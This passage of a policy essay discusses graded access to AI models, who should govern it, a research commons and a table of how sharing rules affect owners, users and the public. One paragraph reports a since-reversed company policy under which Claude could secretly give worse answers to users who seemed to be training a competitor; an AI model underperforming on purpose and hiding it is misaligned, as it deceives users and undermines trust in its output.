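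Restricting access can also be hard to reverse. A government that withholds a model today can release it next year only if the company holding it is still willing to obey. So neither complete openness nor complete restriction preserves every option.

Sharing rules conflict with safety in far fewer cases than people often suggest. The difficult cases are general research models and discoveries in a few fields, such as virology and code-breaking. A levy on royalties spreads no dangerous ability, and a compulsory licence on a battery additive or a heart drug spreads very little.

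### Graded access and who would control it

Graded access gives different people different levels of use. The public might get a model that refuses dangerous requests. Biologists at approved laboratories could get help with viruses if they accept logging of their work. Outside evaluators could examine unreleased models and training records, and a few government inspectors could see evidence too sensitive for anyone else. No one outside the owner's organisation would need to download the weights.

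AI companies already restrict some models to customers they approve, which lets them exclude competitors in the name of safety. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy under which Claude could give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model, without telling them. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism.

A government agency would have less reason to protect a company's sales, but it might favour its own country's companies or punish critics, and it could refuse foreign researchers, who have no vote. An independent body may be better. One precedent in medical research is UK Biobank, a charity that holds genetic and health data on about 500,000 volunteers. Approved researchers from universities and companies in many countries can use the data for a fee, and must return their results for others to use. Companies that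 paid for genetic sequencing first got a period of exclusive access.

UK Biobank controls its own data, but a body in charge of access to AI would depend on models that belong to others. It would need a legal right to give approved users access to them, including unreleased ones, and enough compute for those users. It would also need published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a way to appeal. The law could forbid it to reject an applicant merely for competing with the model's owner.

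The research commons proposed in the essay would go further by giving scientists from many institutions their own large computing systems and advanced models. According to the essay, a commons could not match the budgets of the largest AI companies, but scarcity might push researchers towards new methods. If the commons built a very capable model, its managers would face the same question of whom to admit.

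### How the rules affect each claimant

The table compares the likely effects of each rule on its own. Shortening patent terms would work much like moving inventions into the public domain earlier, and public compute would mainly reduce the income of private compute owners.

| Rule | Model owner | Users | Compute owners | Laboratory owners | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory patent licences | Loses little, because its main assets are secrets | Patent holders lose exclusivity; small rivals gain | Little change | Gain if they know how to make the product | Lower prices, but perhaps fewer new products |
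| Forced release of models | Loses its lead and may invest less | Gain a choice of providers | Gain from wider demand for chips | Gain bargaining power | More competition and more danger of misuse |
| Discoveries in the public domain | Loses patents but keeps the model | Can build on others' results but not exclude rivals | Gain if more people do research | Gain, unless nobody pays for testing | Free use, once someone has paid for validation |
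| Copyleft | Little change if it runs the software privately | Gain shared tools but must share versions they distribute | Little change | Little change | Published improvements stay available |
| Tax on proprietary technology | Pays, or shares to avoid paying | May get open models or higher prices | Gain if open models spread | Gain if open models spread | Tax revenue or access, depending on the rate |
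| Buyouts and prizes | Gains if its own discoveries win | Can earn a reward without selling a product | Gain from extra research | Gain if prizes pay for testing | Free use after a buyout, at taxpayers' expense |
| Royalties to a public fund | Loses income but keeps control | May pay part of the levy through higher prices | Gain if the fund buys compute from them | Little change | Income, but no direct control |
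| Graded access | Must admit users it would have refused | Approved users gain; others may not | Little change | Gain if approved | More outside checks, if the gatekeeper is independent |
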